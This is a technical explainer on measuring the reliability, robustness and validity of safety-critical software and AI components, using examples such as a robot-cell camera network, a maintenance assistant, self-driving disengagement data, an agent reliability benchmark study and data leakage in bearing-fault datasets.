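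The safety case for the robot cell cites 2,000 staged entries in which the network recognised the person every time. By this rule, these entries support a claim of about one miss in 670 entries. At one entry an hour, that could mean one missed person every four weeks. Even this claim assumes that the entries were independent and representative. If twenty volunteers in similar overalls each walked in a hundred times, the 2,000 results contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones would.

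Demonstrating a rate of one dangerous failure per million hours would take about three million failure-free hours, or some 340 years for one robot cell. A hundred identical cells could accumulate those hours in about three and a half years. If one failure occurred along the way, the total needed would rise to about 4.7 million hours. If the fault were corrected, the count would have to restart, because the corrected system is a different one.

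Low-demand systems are easier to test. Showing that a system meets the upper limit of SIL 4 in low-demand mode takes about 30,000 simulated demands, which may be feasible for a shutdown system even though that many real demands would take many lifetimes to occur. In high-demand or continuous mode, showing this takes about 34,000 years of testing.

### The limits argued in 1993

Two papers in 1993 argued that testing cannot establish the reliability that the most critical software needs. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, wrote *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* with aircraft controls in mind. They took a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Observing even one failure would take 1.1 million years when testing one copy of the system, and 114 years when testing 10,000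 copies.

Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut, reliability growth models, which extrapolate the improvement seen as each fault is corrected. In one experiment, removing six faults from a program reduced its probability of failure per input from 0.98 to below 0.001. They fitted a curve to these figures and found that developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining faults rarely cause failures.

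Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an assessor should believe after a period without failures. They treated the failure rate as unknown, started from a form of complete ignorance about it, and updated that belief with the test results. After *t*₀ failure-free hours, the probability of a further *t* hours without failure is

*R*(*t*) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is about 9%. An assessor who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants to claim a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours must believe before the test begins that the system is nearly that reliable.

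Littlewood and Strigini also doubted the alternatives to testing. A development method's good record is weak evidence when the record is short. If the method has succeeded eight times out of eight, and the assessor started with no opinion, the expected probability of success next time is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%. A mathematical proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be inaccurate. They concluded that nobody could validate "ultra-high" dependability in complex software before extensive use.

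Readers often took this to mean that no software could support a claim of fewer than about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny having set any such figure and call a universal limit absurd in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short article looking back at the debate. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but doubts about the simulator and the oracle limit the claims that such tests can support. Some requirements had also become stricter. The protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England needed a PFD of 10⁻⁷, and a later reactor design for the UK called for 10⁻⁹.

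### Random and systematic failures

The difficulty is less severe for hardware because many hardware failures are random. A relay contact may weld shut or a wire may corrode at a time nobody can predict. Manufacturers can collect failure rates for these parts, and engineers can combine them into a failure rate for the whole circuit. IEC 61508 distinguishes random failures from systematic ones, which have a definite cause in the design, manufacture or instructions. A systematic failure happens again whenever the same circumstances occur, until someone removes the cause.

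Software failures are systematic. Butler and Finelli point out that software does not wear out or break and its faults are present from the start. In one sense, they write, software is either correct or incorrect, and its reliability is meaningless. They still use probabilities because the inputs arrive partly by chance. The network that misses people with panels, for example, will fail at unpredictable times if nobody knows when the next person with a panel will appear.

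The distinction matters when engineers duplicate equipment. If two relays each fail independently once in 1,000 demands, both fail on the same demand once in a million. Two copies of the camera network make the same mistakes. Networks from two separate teams would help, but probably less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too. Experiments with conventional programs had found that using different versions improved reliability, but by much less than independence would predict.

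For software, therefore, IEC 61508 relies mainly on prescribed development methods, such as design rules, reviews and kinds of testing, and requires more rigour at higher levels. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, while acknowledging that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Aircraft software certification took a similar approach. Littlewood and Strigini describe its guidance as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove it has been achieved, accepting other evidence that is insufficient.

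This leaves a gap between the development methods and the number in the SIL table. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what reliability they could claim for software developed with the methods for a given level. In their view, good practice is evidence that the software may contain no relevant faults, rather than direct evidence for a particular failure rate.

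### Borrowing confidence from the design

Confidence that a system has no faults can greatly reduce the testing needed to show that it is reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby use this to explain how regulators can reasonably certify airliners. A catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire life of all aircraft of a type, which they put at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes. This requires a failure rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. With testing alone, it would take 10⁹ hours (about 115,000 years) without a failure to give even a 50% chance of another 10⁹ hours without one.

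But engineers already know something about an aircraft's control system before they test it, because they have analysed its hazards, reviewed its design and checked the program against the specification. Suppose this work leaves them 95% confident that the system contains no dangerous fault. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, after *n* hours of testing without a failure, the engineers can use a method called conservative Bayesian inference to conclude that another 10*n* failure-free hours are likely.

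The method is conservative because it assumes the worst about the remaining 5%. If the system does contain a fault, the engineers do not guess how often it causes a failure. They use whichever rate *λ* gives the worst prediction. For a further 10*n* hours, they look for the lowest value of

(0.95 + 0.05e^(−11*λn*)) / (0.95 + 0.05e^(−*λn*))

The worst case is an intermediate failure rate, because the test would probably have revealed the fault if the rate were very high, and the fault would hardly matter if it were very low. In this worst case, the chance of no failure is 96%. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an assessor with no prior confidence gives 9% for the same period.

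Most of that 96% comes from the 95% confidence the engineers started with. If they had been only 50% confident in the design, the same test would guarantee a chance of only about 60%. The result is therefore unjustified if the engineers cannot justify their prior.

Even a tenfold gain would leave 10⁸ hours of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby reduce the testing further with an argument they call bootstrapping. The 10⁹ hours cover the whole life of the fleet, but only a few aircraft fly in the first year, so the engineers might need confidence in only 10⁵ hours. With the same tenfold gain, this takes 10⁴ hours of testing, which ten copies of the system could complete in six weeks. If the first year passes without a dangerous failure, its 10⁵ hours support a claim about the next 10⁶, and so on as the fleet grows. The argument depends on the system staying the same, since after an update it is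 unclear how many of the accumulated hours still count.

Passengers in the first year bear more of the uncertainty than later ones. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, shows how much a little doubt can matter. Suppose 90% of newly certified aircraft types have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, but 10% turn out much worse, at 10⁻². For a passenger who cannot tell them apart, the risk could be as high as

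0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

The bad 10% of types account for almost all of the overall failure rate. Strigini recommends adding a second, more modest argument that holds even if the main claim is wrong. If that argument showed that the bad types fail at a rate of at most 10⁻⁴, for example, the overall rate would fall to about 10⁻⁵. Safe operation under strict monitoring then lowers it further.

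### Whether AI components qualify

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that conservative Bayesian inference may not be usable for systems with AI components, because the prior confidence it requires comes from understanding the design, which is not possible in the same way with a neural network.

The doubt is justified for the camera network, which has already misclassified ten of 2,000 test images. Nobody can be 95% confident that it has no faults. Its probability of being perfect is practically zero, so the worst-case calculation gives no guarantee. The engineers could claim instead that its failure rate in the cell is too low to matter. But they would still need a reason to believe this before testing, and if the only reason is an earlier set of tests, their claim again depends on counting trials.

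Researchers who work with operational profiles instead give up the claim of perfection and measure how often the component fails. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) describe a method for classifiers such as the camera network. They use the PFD formula with images in place of demands to measure the probability of misclassification per random input, where "random" means drawn from the operational profile.

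One method estimates the operational profile from a set of images from the intended use. It then estimates what share of many small variations around each image the network misclassifies. A statistical model combines these local results, giving more weight to regions that occur more often in use, to estimate the misclassification probability with a confidence bound.

The local step needs correct labels for the variations, which are too numerous to label by hand. Dong and colleagues rely on a finding that pictures of different classes in real image datasets lie some distance apart. That distance is several times larger than the variations they consider, so a slightly altered picture of a person should still be a picture of a person. A classifier that answers "dog" to every picture is perfectly stable but useless, and checking its answers against the labels keeps the method from rewarding that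 stability.

This approach gets more information from each image than a pass or fail result does. But small pixel changes do not turn a picture of a woman with empty hands into one of a woman with a panel. If the original images contain no panels, neither the local tests nor the estimated profile will reveal the problem. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to collect enough samples from the enormous space of possible images.

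*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's reliability as the probability that a specified number of future tasks will all succeed under a given operational profile. If the maintenance assistant gets one draft in 1,000 wrong, the chance that the next 100 are all correct is 90%, and for the next 1,000 it is 37%. The method groups tasks into related kinds, so results on one kind can inform the estimate for another. Users state a range of prior beliefs instead of a single one, and get a range of reliability estimates.

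Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that each task is independent and starts in a fresh session without memory of earlier ones. This may fit a technician who asks one question and closes the window, but not an AI agent that carries information from one step to the next. They say that such systems need a fundamentally different model. Zhao, who worked on both methods, proposes a research programme for language models that includes errors by the judges and dependence between interactions. He says that validating the programme as a whole is an open research task.

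Testing can therefore support modest claims of reliability, but the doubt about very strong ones remains. Three thousand independent and representative entries without a miss would support a claim of one miss in 1,000 for the camera network, and a factory could probably stage them. A claim of one in a million would need three million entries, unless something other than testing justified more confidence. Designers can also arrange the rest of the system so that the software does not have to be that reliable. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini cited a UK nuclear industry guideline of this kind, which did not allow anyone to assume a PFD better than 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software.

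### An analysis of 479 disengagements

Once a system is in use, its operating record can replace some of these assumptions, if someone also records how much the system is used. Pan and colleagues show this with data from self-driving cars on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Companies testing there had to report each disengagement, when a car leaves autonomous mode, and four companies reported 479.

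Waymo had the most disengagements, 224, but it drove by far the most miles, so its rate was the lowest of the four at 0.083 per 1,000 miles. Zoox had only 58 disengagements, but its rate was 0.593 per 1,000 miles, about seven times Waymo's.

To see whether the cars were improving, Pan and colleagues modelled the expected number of disengagements for each company in month *t* as

e^(*α* + *βt*) × miles driven

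Here *α* sets the starting level, and *β* describes the monthly trend in the rate per mile. A negative *β* means improvement. Waymo's estimated *β* was −0.021, a fall of about 2% a month, which would add up to roughly 40% over two years.

The uncertainty in that estimate depends on how much the monthly counts scatter. The Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts, assumes that the variance equals the mean. On that assumption, the standard error of Waymo's trend was 0.011. The estimate was almost two standard errors below zero, which looks like weak evidence of improvement.

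But the variance of Waymo's counts was about twice what the Poisson model predicts, a problem called overdispersion. Pan and colleagues corrected for it by multiplying the standard error by the square root of 2.03, which gave 0.016. The estimate did not change, but it was now only 1.3 standard errors below zero, which chance could easily explain. The intervals in the table use the corrected standard errors.

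| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change in rate per month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Cruise and Pony AI still show improvement after the correction. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest course for Waymo is to keep monitoring and not to report progress. Waymo's cars may still have improved, since the data are also compatible with a fall of 5% a month. The correction does not explain the extra variation, which could come from changes in the fleet or its routes.

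A disengagement is also an imperfect measure of danger, because it is not itself a crash and a car can behave hazardously without anyone taking over. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often any of these cars would have hurt someone.

Even so, the California records include the number of miles driven, a measure of use that most records of AI failures lack. Pan and colleagues found no comparable field data for AI agents. Incident reports help people understand causes, but they cannot yield a failure rate without a measure of use. The chemical plant would have the same problem if it kept a file of the maintenance assistant's bad drafts without counting how many drafts the technicians had requested.

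## Robustness and predictability under varied conditions

A failure rate is an average over the expected mix of conditions, so it can be low even if the system performs badly in one of them. Engineers therefore also need to know how much performance drops outside normal conditions (robustness) and whether people can foresee when the system is likely to fail (predictability).

### Robust and reliable are different

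Suppose the factory is choosing between two camera networks, A and B. With a clean lens, A misses one person in 1,000 and B misses three. With a film of dust on the lens, A misses 100 in 1,000, while B still misses three. If the lens is dusty for 1% of entries, A's overall miss rate is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.002

or two in 1,000. Under these operating conditions A is more reliable than B, although B is far more robust to dust. A loses its lead once the lens is dusty for more than about 2% of entries, and a blocked extractor fan could cause that within a day.

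A common measure of robustness is the share of normal performance that remains under a disturbance. A detector that recognises 99.9% of people with a clean lens and 90% with a dusty one keeps about 90% of its performance, but it misses 100 times as many people. For a safety function, the ratio of the failure rates is more informative.

In *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) define robustness as stability under disturbances in the data, the environment or the modelling assumptions. They discuss healthcare, power grids and underground exploration, and consider robustness the dominant problem in power grids. They link poor robustness to underspecification. For example, two models, A and B, could be trained on the same images, and a test with a clean lens would favour A.

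Xiao and colleagues also argue that improving a model cannot fully make up for what its sensors failed to record. If dust completely hides a person's outline, more training will not recover it, and the factory needs a cleaner lens or a second sensor. This argument is conceptual, so the engineers would still have to measure how much dust the network tolerates. They could stage entries with several thicknesses of dust, in low sun, under flickering lamps, and with the camera tilted by a worn mount. They should report each condition separately, because an average could hide a failure like A's.

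Sensor faults need a different kind of test. If the camera freezes and keeps sending the same picture of an empty cell, the network will correctly classify every copy as "no person" while someone walks up to the arm. Testing the network on labelled images cannot reveal this problem.

### Calibration and discrimination

A system's stated confidence can warn people of its failures. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches actual success. In a perfectly calibrated system, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is the degree to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

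A system can be good at one and poor at the other. Suppose the chemical plant tries two versions of the maintenance assistant, and each gets 80 of its 100 drafts right.

- Version 1 gives every draft a confidence of 80%. Its calibration is perfect, but the number gives no hint as to which drafts are wrong.
- Version 2 gives each right draft 60% and each wrong draft 40%. Its calibration is poor, because the drafts at 60% are always right and those at 40% are always wrong. Its discrimination is perfect.

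A supervisor who reviews every draft below 50% reads only the 20 wrong ones with version 2, but has to read all 100 drafts to find them with version 1. The plant could also correct version 2's calibration by relabelling its confidence levels to match past results. Relabelling can't repair version 1, because every draft has the same confidence level.

The usual calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success, which gives 1.0 for version 1 and 0.6 for version 2. To measure discrimination, engineers pair every right draft with every wrong one and count how often the right one has the higher confidence. If ties count as half, version 1 scores 0.5, no better than chance, and version 2 scores 1.0.

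The Brier score combines the two properties. It takes the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). In the form used here, the average of these squares is subtracted from 1, so that higher is better:

Version 1: 1 − (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²) = 0.84

Version 2: 1 − (0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.4²) = 0.84

The two versions have the same Brier score, although version 2 is much more useful to the supervisor, so plant staff could not tell them apart from that score alone.

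### A study of 15 models

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured robustness, predictability and the consistency of repeated runs in AI agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a database. The tasks came from office work and customer service, not industry, but the maintenance assistant would face some of the same disturbances if it searched manuals and equipment records by itself.

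The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It uses two benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, using files and reasoning in several steps, and an answer counts only if it matches the correct one. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from simulated airline customers, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the rest.

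Their protocol has these parts:

- Each agent attempts every task five times under the same conditions. The temperature is zero where the provider allows users to set it, so for those models the remaining variation comes from rounding and server load.
- Another language model rewrites each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning. The rewritten versions imitate hurried users, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
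- The test software makes some of the agent's tool calls fail.
- The test software also changes the format of tools and data, for example by renaming fields or writing "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".
- After each task, the agent rates its confidence in its own result from 0 to 100.

There are other ways to estimate confidence, such as reading the model's internal probabilities. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-assessment because people who use these models through the vendor's standard interface usually can't access the internals. The plant would have the same limitation.

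### Consistency across repeated runs

The measure of outcome consistency uses the share of runs that succeed on each task, written *p̂*. The score for one task is

(2*p̂* − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. If an agent solves a task in four runs out of five, *p̂* is 0.8 and the score is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. Three successes out of five give 0.04. Five successes give 1, and so do five failures, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, until four readers pointed out the mistake.

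Results for all 15 agents are online in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The table below compares an early small model, Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024), with GPT-5.2 (December 2025, the version without extended reasoning) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The GAIA figures come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for that test, and the τ-bench figures come from Princeton's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. On every measure except accuracy, 1 is the best possible score.

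| Measure | GAIA: Claude 3 Haiku | GAIA: GPT-5.2 | GAIA: GPT-5.5 | τ-bench: Claude 3 Haiku | τ-bench: GPT-5.2 | τ-bench: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
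| Robustness to changed formats | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Calibration | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

On GAIA, GPT-5.5 was almost twice as accurate as GPT-5.2, but its outcome consistency was only 0.02 higher. Claude 3 Haiku solved only about one task in eight, but its outcome consistency matched the highest among the 15 agents because it failed most tasks on every run.

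Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task, which makes their runs vary more. Part of the effect is probably arithmetic, because an agent with accuracy *a* cannot have an outcome consistency below (2*a* − 1)². Claude 3 Haiku therefore could not have scored below 0.55 on GAIA, whereas GPT-5.5 could have scored as low as 0.07. The measure depends on accuracy more than the researchers intended, and it favours models that nearly always fail as much as those that nearly always succeed.

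Two more measures compare the actions the agent takes to reach its result in different runs. Suppose the maintenance assistant looks up the manual, checks the state of the line and writes a draft, but in the next run checks the line before looking up the manual. The first measure compares the mix of actions and gives 1, because both runs use the same actions equally often. The second compares their order by counting the changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. Here it takes two changes in a sequence of three, so the score is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

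Agents generally scored higher on the mix than on the order. On GAIA, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 on the mix and 0.53 on the order. Varying the order may be harmless in web research, but in a plant it matters a great deal whether a technician drains a line before or after opening it.

The amount of computing also varied from run to run. GPT-5.5's score for this on GAIA was 0.61, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about half the average cost or time. The assistant's average response time would be a poor guide to whether it would meet a deadline.

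### Rewording, faults and changed formats

Each of the three robustness scores is the agent's accuracy under a disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. Rewording requests without changing their meaning caused the largest differences between models. On GAIA, the rewording scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, so the lowest-scoring agent's accuracy fell by about a third.

Most models did better on τ-bench than on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues explain that an airline request leads to a small set of valid actions however the customer words it. On GAIA, a slight misreading can send the agent on a different web search, and each later step builds on the mistake. The plant could therefore have technicians pick the equipment and the job from a list, which leaves less room for variation than a question in their own words.

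Tool faults appeared to do little damage. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy, while GPT-5.2 kept 62%. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents can handle technical failures but still have trouble when the wording changes.

However, the faults were milder than they sound. The test software interfered with one call in five, through faults such as timeouts and server errors. According to the published pseudocode, it then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases, so only about 2% of calls would have returned an error to the agent. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent could cope with a server that is down for an hour. Rabanser and colleagues say that their disturbances cover only a small part of what happens in real use, and leave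 out database migrations and new versions of an interface.

A model can also score high on robustness because its accuracy is already so low that it has little room to fall. Claude 3 Haiku scored a perfect 1.00 for robustness to rewording on τ-bench, where it solved only a fifth of the tasks under normal conditions.

### Confidence after the task

Calibration improved a great deal. On τ-bench, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success was 67 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku and 11 for GPT-5.5. Models usually erred by being overconfident. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

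Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.2. The most accurate agent in Princeton's tracker solved 80.0% of tasks across the two benchmarks and had a calibration score of 0.80, but its discrimination was 0.54, close to chance. As with version 1 of the maintenance assistant, the agent's confidence gives a fair idea of how often it is right, but not of which answers to check.

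With a discrimination of 0.54, people who review only the cases the assistant flags as doubtful would find hardly more errors than if they picked cases at random. The plant should measure discrimination on its own maintenance questions before it relies on the assistant to flag its bad drafts.

### Rule violations and the overall score

Rabanser and colleagues also measure safety, which they define narrowly. A language model, GPT-4o, checks the record of each run for violations of rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity, and grades how serious they are. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 6%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. The average severity of GPT-5.5's violations was 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high.

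The overall score averages the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave out rule violations because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. This is sensible for safety, but the same reasoning applies to the scores they do average. An agent's excellent robustness to tool faults could offset its poor discrimination in the overall score, and the supervisor would still miss the bad drafts.

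They conclude that 24 months of development brought only small gains in reliability. Across both benchmarks, the overall reliability score was 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.84 for GPT-5.5. Whether that gain is small depends on what it is compared with. The distance to a perfect score fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.16, while the share of failed tasks fell by about two-thirds, from 83% to 29%. These figures are stronger evidence that reliability lagged behind accuracy than that it barely improved. The gains were smaller on GAIA than on τ-bench.

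The overall score cannot be converted into a probability of failure, so it is not a reliability in the sense of the previous section. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the classical definition, but argue that general-purpose agents have no agreed definition of failure, no fixed operational profile and no settled operating conditions. The plant could specify all three for its assistant by listing the omissions that count as dangerous, recording what technicians ask, and restricting the assistant to certain equipment. It could then measure a failure rate, and use the separate scores to find out what makes failures more likely.

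### Limits of the study

The results come from two benchmarks, each run with only one scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools). Another scaffold might give quite different results. The findings on rule violations depend on a language model's judgment, which can be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues add that a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the higher temperatures some tasks need.

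The τ-bench results also rest on few runs. The three accuracies in the table correspond to 16, 47 and 62 successes out of 78, which suggests that the online figures come from three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not the five in the protocol. With either number of runs, one task going from constant failure to constant success raises accuracy by almost four percentage points, so small differences between models on this benchmark may be due to chance.

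### Two objections

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy, because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. If an agent always fails on the same kind of task, engineers can find the cause or keep it away from those tasks, but they can do neither if it fails on different tasks each time. Some people may object that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a model with 100% accuracy is automatically consistent, and can be perfectly calibrated by always stating complete certainty, but they reply that current agents are far from that point.

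The reply is convincing for the accuracies in the study. The objection is stronger at higher accuracies because the formula then allows less inconsistency, so an agent with 99% accuracy cannot score below 0.96. But a benchmark measures accuracy only on its own wording and formats, so even perfect accuracy would not show how the agent handles a technician's hurried note. An accuracy of 99% would also mean one wrong draft in 100, which may be far too many for work on pressurised lines.

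The other objection is that consistency is not always desirable. A tool for generating ideas is of little use if it produces the same ideas every time, and an agent that can reach a result in several ways may overcome an obstacle that would stop a more rigid agent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and advise users to omit or reweight the measures that do not suit their purpose.

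## Validity of the tests and of the requirement

Engineers can measure repeatability, reliability and robustness precisely with a test that has little to do with safety. Such a test lacks validity. Validity covers three questions: whether the requirement is the right one, whether the test measures what its users think it measures (construct validity), and whether the result holds at another site or on other equipment (external validity).

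### The kneeling worker

Suppose the robot cell must meet the earlier requirement that the arm shall be at rest within 0.5 seconds of a person crossing the line. The system restarts the arm as soon as the network outputs "no person". A worker walks in and the arm stops in time. She kneels to pick up a dropped casting, the network classifies the next image as "no person", and the arm starts moving again beside her. The system has still met the requirement, which covers only stopping the arm.

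The engineers now add that the arm must stay at rest while anyone is in the cell. This improves the requirement, but the test may still be invalid. Suppose everyone in the 2,000 test images is standing or walking. The network classifies 1,990 images correctly and gives the same scores on every run, so it is repeatable and looks accurate. But its accuracy on these images is evidence only that it recognises upright people. If workers kneel during one entry in 50 and the network misses 40% of them, the arm restarts next to somebody in 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8% of entries. At one entry an hour, that is about once every five days.

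The developers then add kneeling workers to the training and test images, and the new version does well. Another factory, where the floor and the workers' overalls are dark, buys the same cell. The first factory's test was sound, but it gives the second factory little reason to expect the same result.

The second factory needs tests on its own floor, and the missing images require a better test. The best remedy for the restart may be to leave the network unchanged and install a reset button outside the cell, which someone has to press before the arm moves again.

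### Unsafe with nothing broken

The camera, the computer and the brake were all working as their makers intended when the arm restarted. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, uses the term "functional insufficiency" for a weakness that can lead to harm even when nothing is broken. It complements an older standard, ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions. A functional insufficiency can lie in the specification, such as a requirement that leaves out the restart, or in performance, such as a network that does not recognise kneeling people. It leads to harm only under a triggering condition, in this case a worker kneeling.

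ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers can fix or restrict the hazardous scenarios they know about. They must also search for unknown ones, but can never be sure they have found them all.

Functional insufficiency is the usual kind of failure for a trained model. When the camera network got ten of 2,000 test images wrong, its computer carried out every multiplication correctly. The usual self-checks for electronics, such as comparing the stored parameters with a checksum, cannot detect the problem, because the parameters are exactly the ones that training produced. Conventional software can have functional insufficiencies too, but its developers wrote down what it should do in each case. For the network, the training images largely take the place of a specification, so the correct behaviour is unspecified in situations they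 don't cover.

Xiao and colleagues attribute such gaps to the information lost in measuring the physical world and to the wishes left out when people's intentions are turned into a training target. A model can therefore fit its data well and still be invalid in operation. The gap is hardest to notice when both steps omit the same thing. Kneeling workers were missing from both the training images and the test score, so the developers could not have detected the problem from any figure they looked at.

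### Bearings the model has seen before

Factories attach vibration sensors to pumps, motors and conveyors to find damaged bearings before they fail. Researchers have trained many models for this task, and the models often score close to perfect on public datasets. The most widely used dataset comes from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU). Experimenters there machined small pits into the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball of each bearing, then recorded its vibration for about ten seconds at each of four motor loads.

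Researchers commonly cut bearing vibration recordings into short pieces and split them between the training and test sets. A test piece may then come from the same recording as a training piece, or from the same bearing at another load. Every bearing has its own vibration pattern, so a model can score well by recognising the bearing instead of the damage. This is a form of data leakage, a link between inputs and answers that exists only in the dataset.

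In earlier studies, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 40–60% when models were tested on bearings they had not been trained on. But keeping some bearings for the test leaves fewer for training, so the drop may have come from worse models. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* by training each model once and changing only the test set.

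In the experiments on the CWRU bearing dataset, a neural network was trained on three recordings, one for each kind of damage, all with the same pit size and motor load. It was tested on the last fifth of each recording, which had been kept out of training, then on the same three bearings at other loads, and then on bearings with other pit sizes. This was repeated with each of 12 groups of recordings. Similar experiments used datasets from Paderborn and Ottawa.

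The score is the pairwise measure of discrimination from the previous section. Here it is the chance that a network rates a recording with a given kind of damage higher for that damage than a recording without it, averaged over the kinds of damage. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows the results for networks that worked directly on the vibration signal.

| Dataset | New bearings | Same bearings, other conditions | Later part of the same recordings |
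|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU | 63.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Paderborn | 54.3% | 86.9% | 98.6% |
| Ottawa | 87.3% | 90.2% | 99.9% |

On CWRU, the models were perfect on familiar bearings but not far above guessing on new ones. Part of that drop may be due to pit size. Each pit size in this dataset has its own bearings, so the new bearings also had larger or smaller pits than the ones in training. The Paderborn result is less affected by this problem because those bearings had worn naturally, and the score on new bearings was still close to guessing.

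In the Ottawa data, sharing bearings between the training and test sets added only three points. One likely reason is that the experimenters recorded each bearing both healthy and damaged, so recognising a bearing does not reveal its condition. The effect was also limited because only some of the test recordings came from bearings used in training.

The CWRU models learned from only three recordings, none of them from a healthy bearing, and Vieira and colleagues deliberately left the training settings untuned, so the figure of 63.2% does not estimate how well bearing monitors work in general. In a separate experiment with tuned settings and 12 damaged bearings for training, the best score on new CWRU bearings was 85%. To catch 90% of a given kind of damage, that model would raise false alarms on 27% to 42% of the recordings without that damage, depending on the kind.

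The best model in that experiment was a random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees. The best neural network reached only 75%. Leakage can hide such a difference or even reverse it, as Vieira and colleagues show with simulated bearings. They gave each bearing three features that indicate damage and one strong feature that indicates only which bearing it is. The three useful features each differ by 1.5 between healthy and damaged bearings and have random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible accuracy from them is

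Φ(1.5 × √3 / 2) ≈ 90.3%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On bearings from the training set, a flexible model scored above 90.3%, which it could do only by memorising bearings. A small decision tree looked worse in that test, but was better on new bearings when the training set had at least four.

Such leakage is common. Vieira and colleagues cite a review in which 40 of 41 studies that used CWRU data had designs open to this kind of bias. They also checked 18 papers from 2025. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one did not specify the split. Five of the 18 reported results of 100%.

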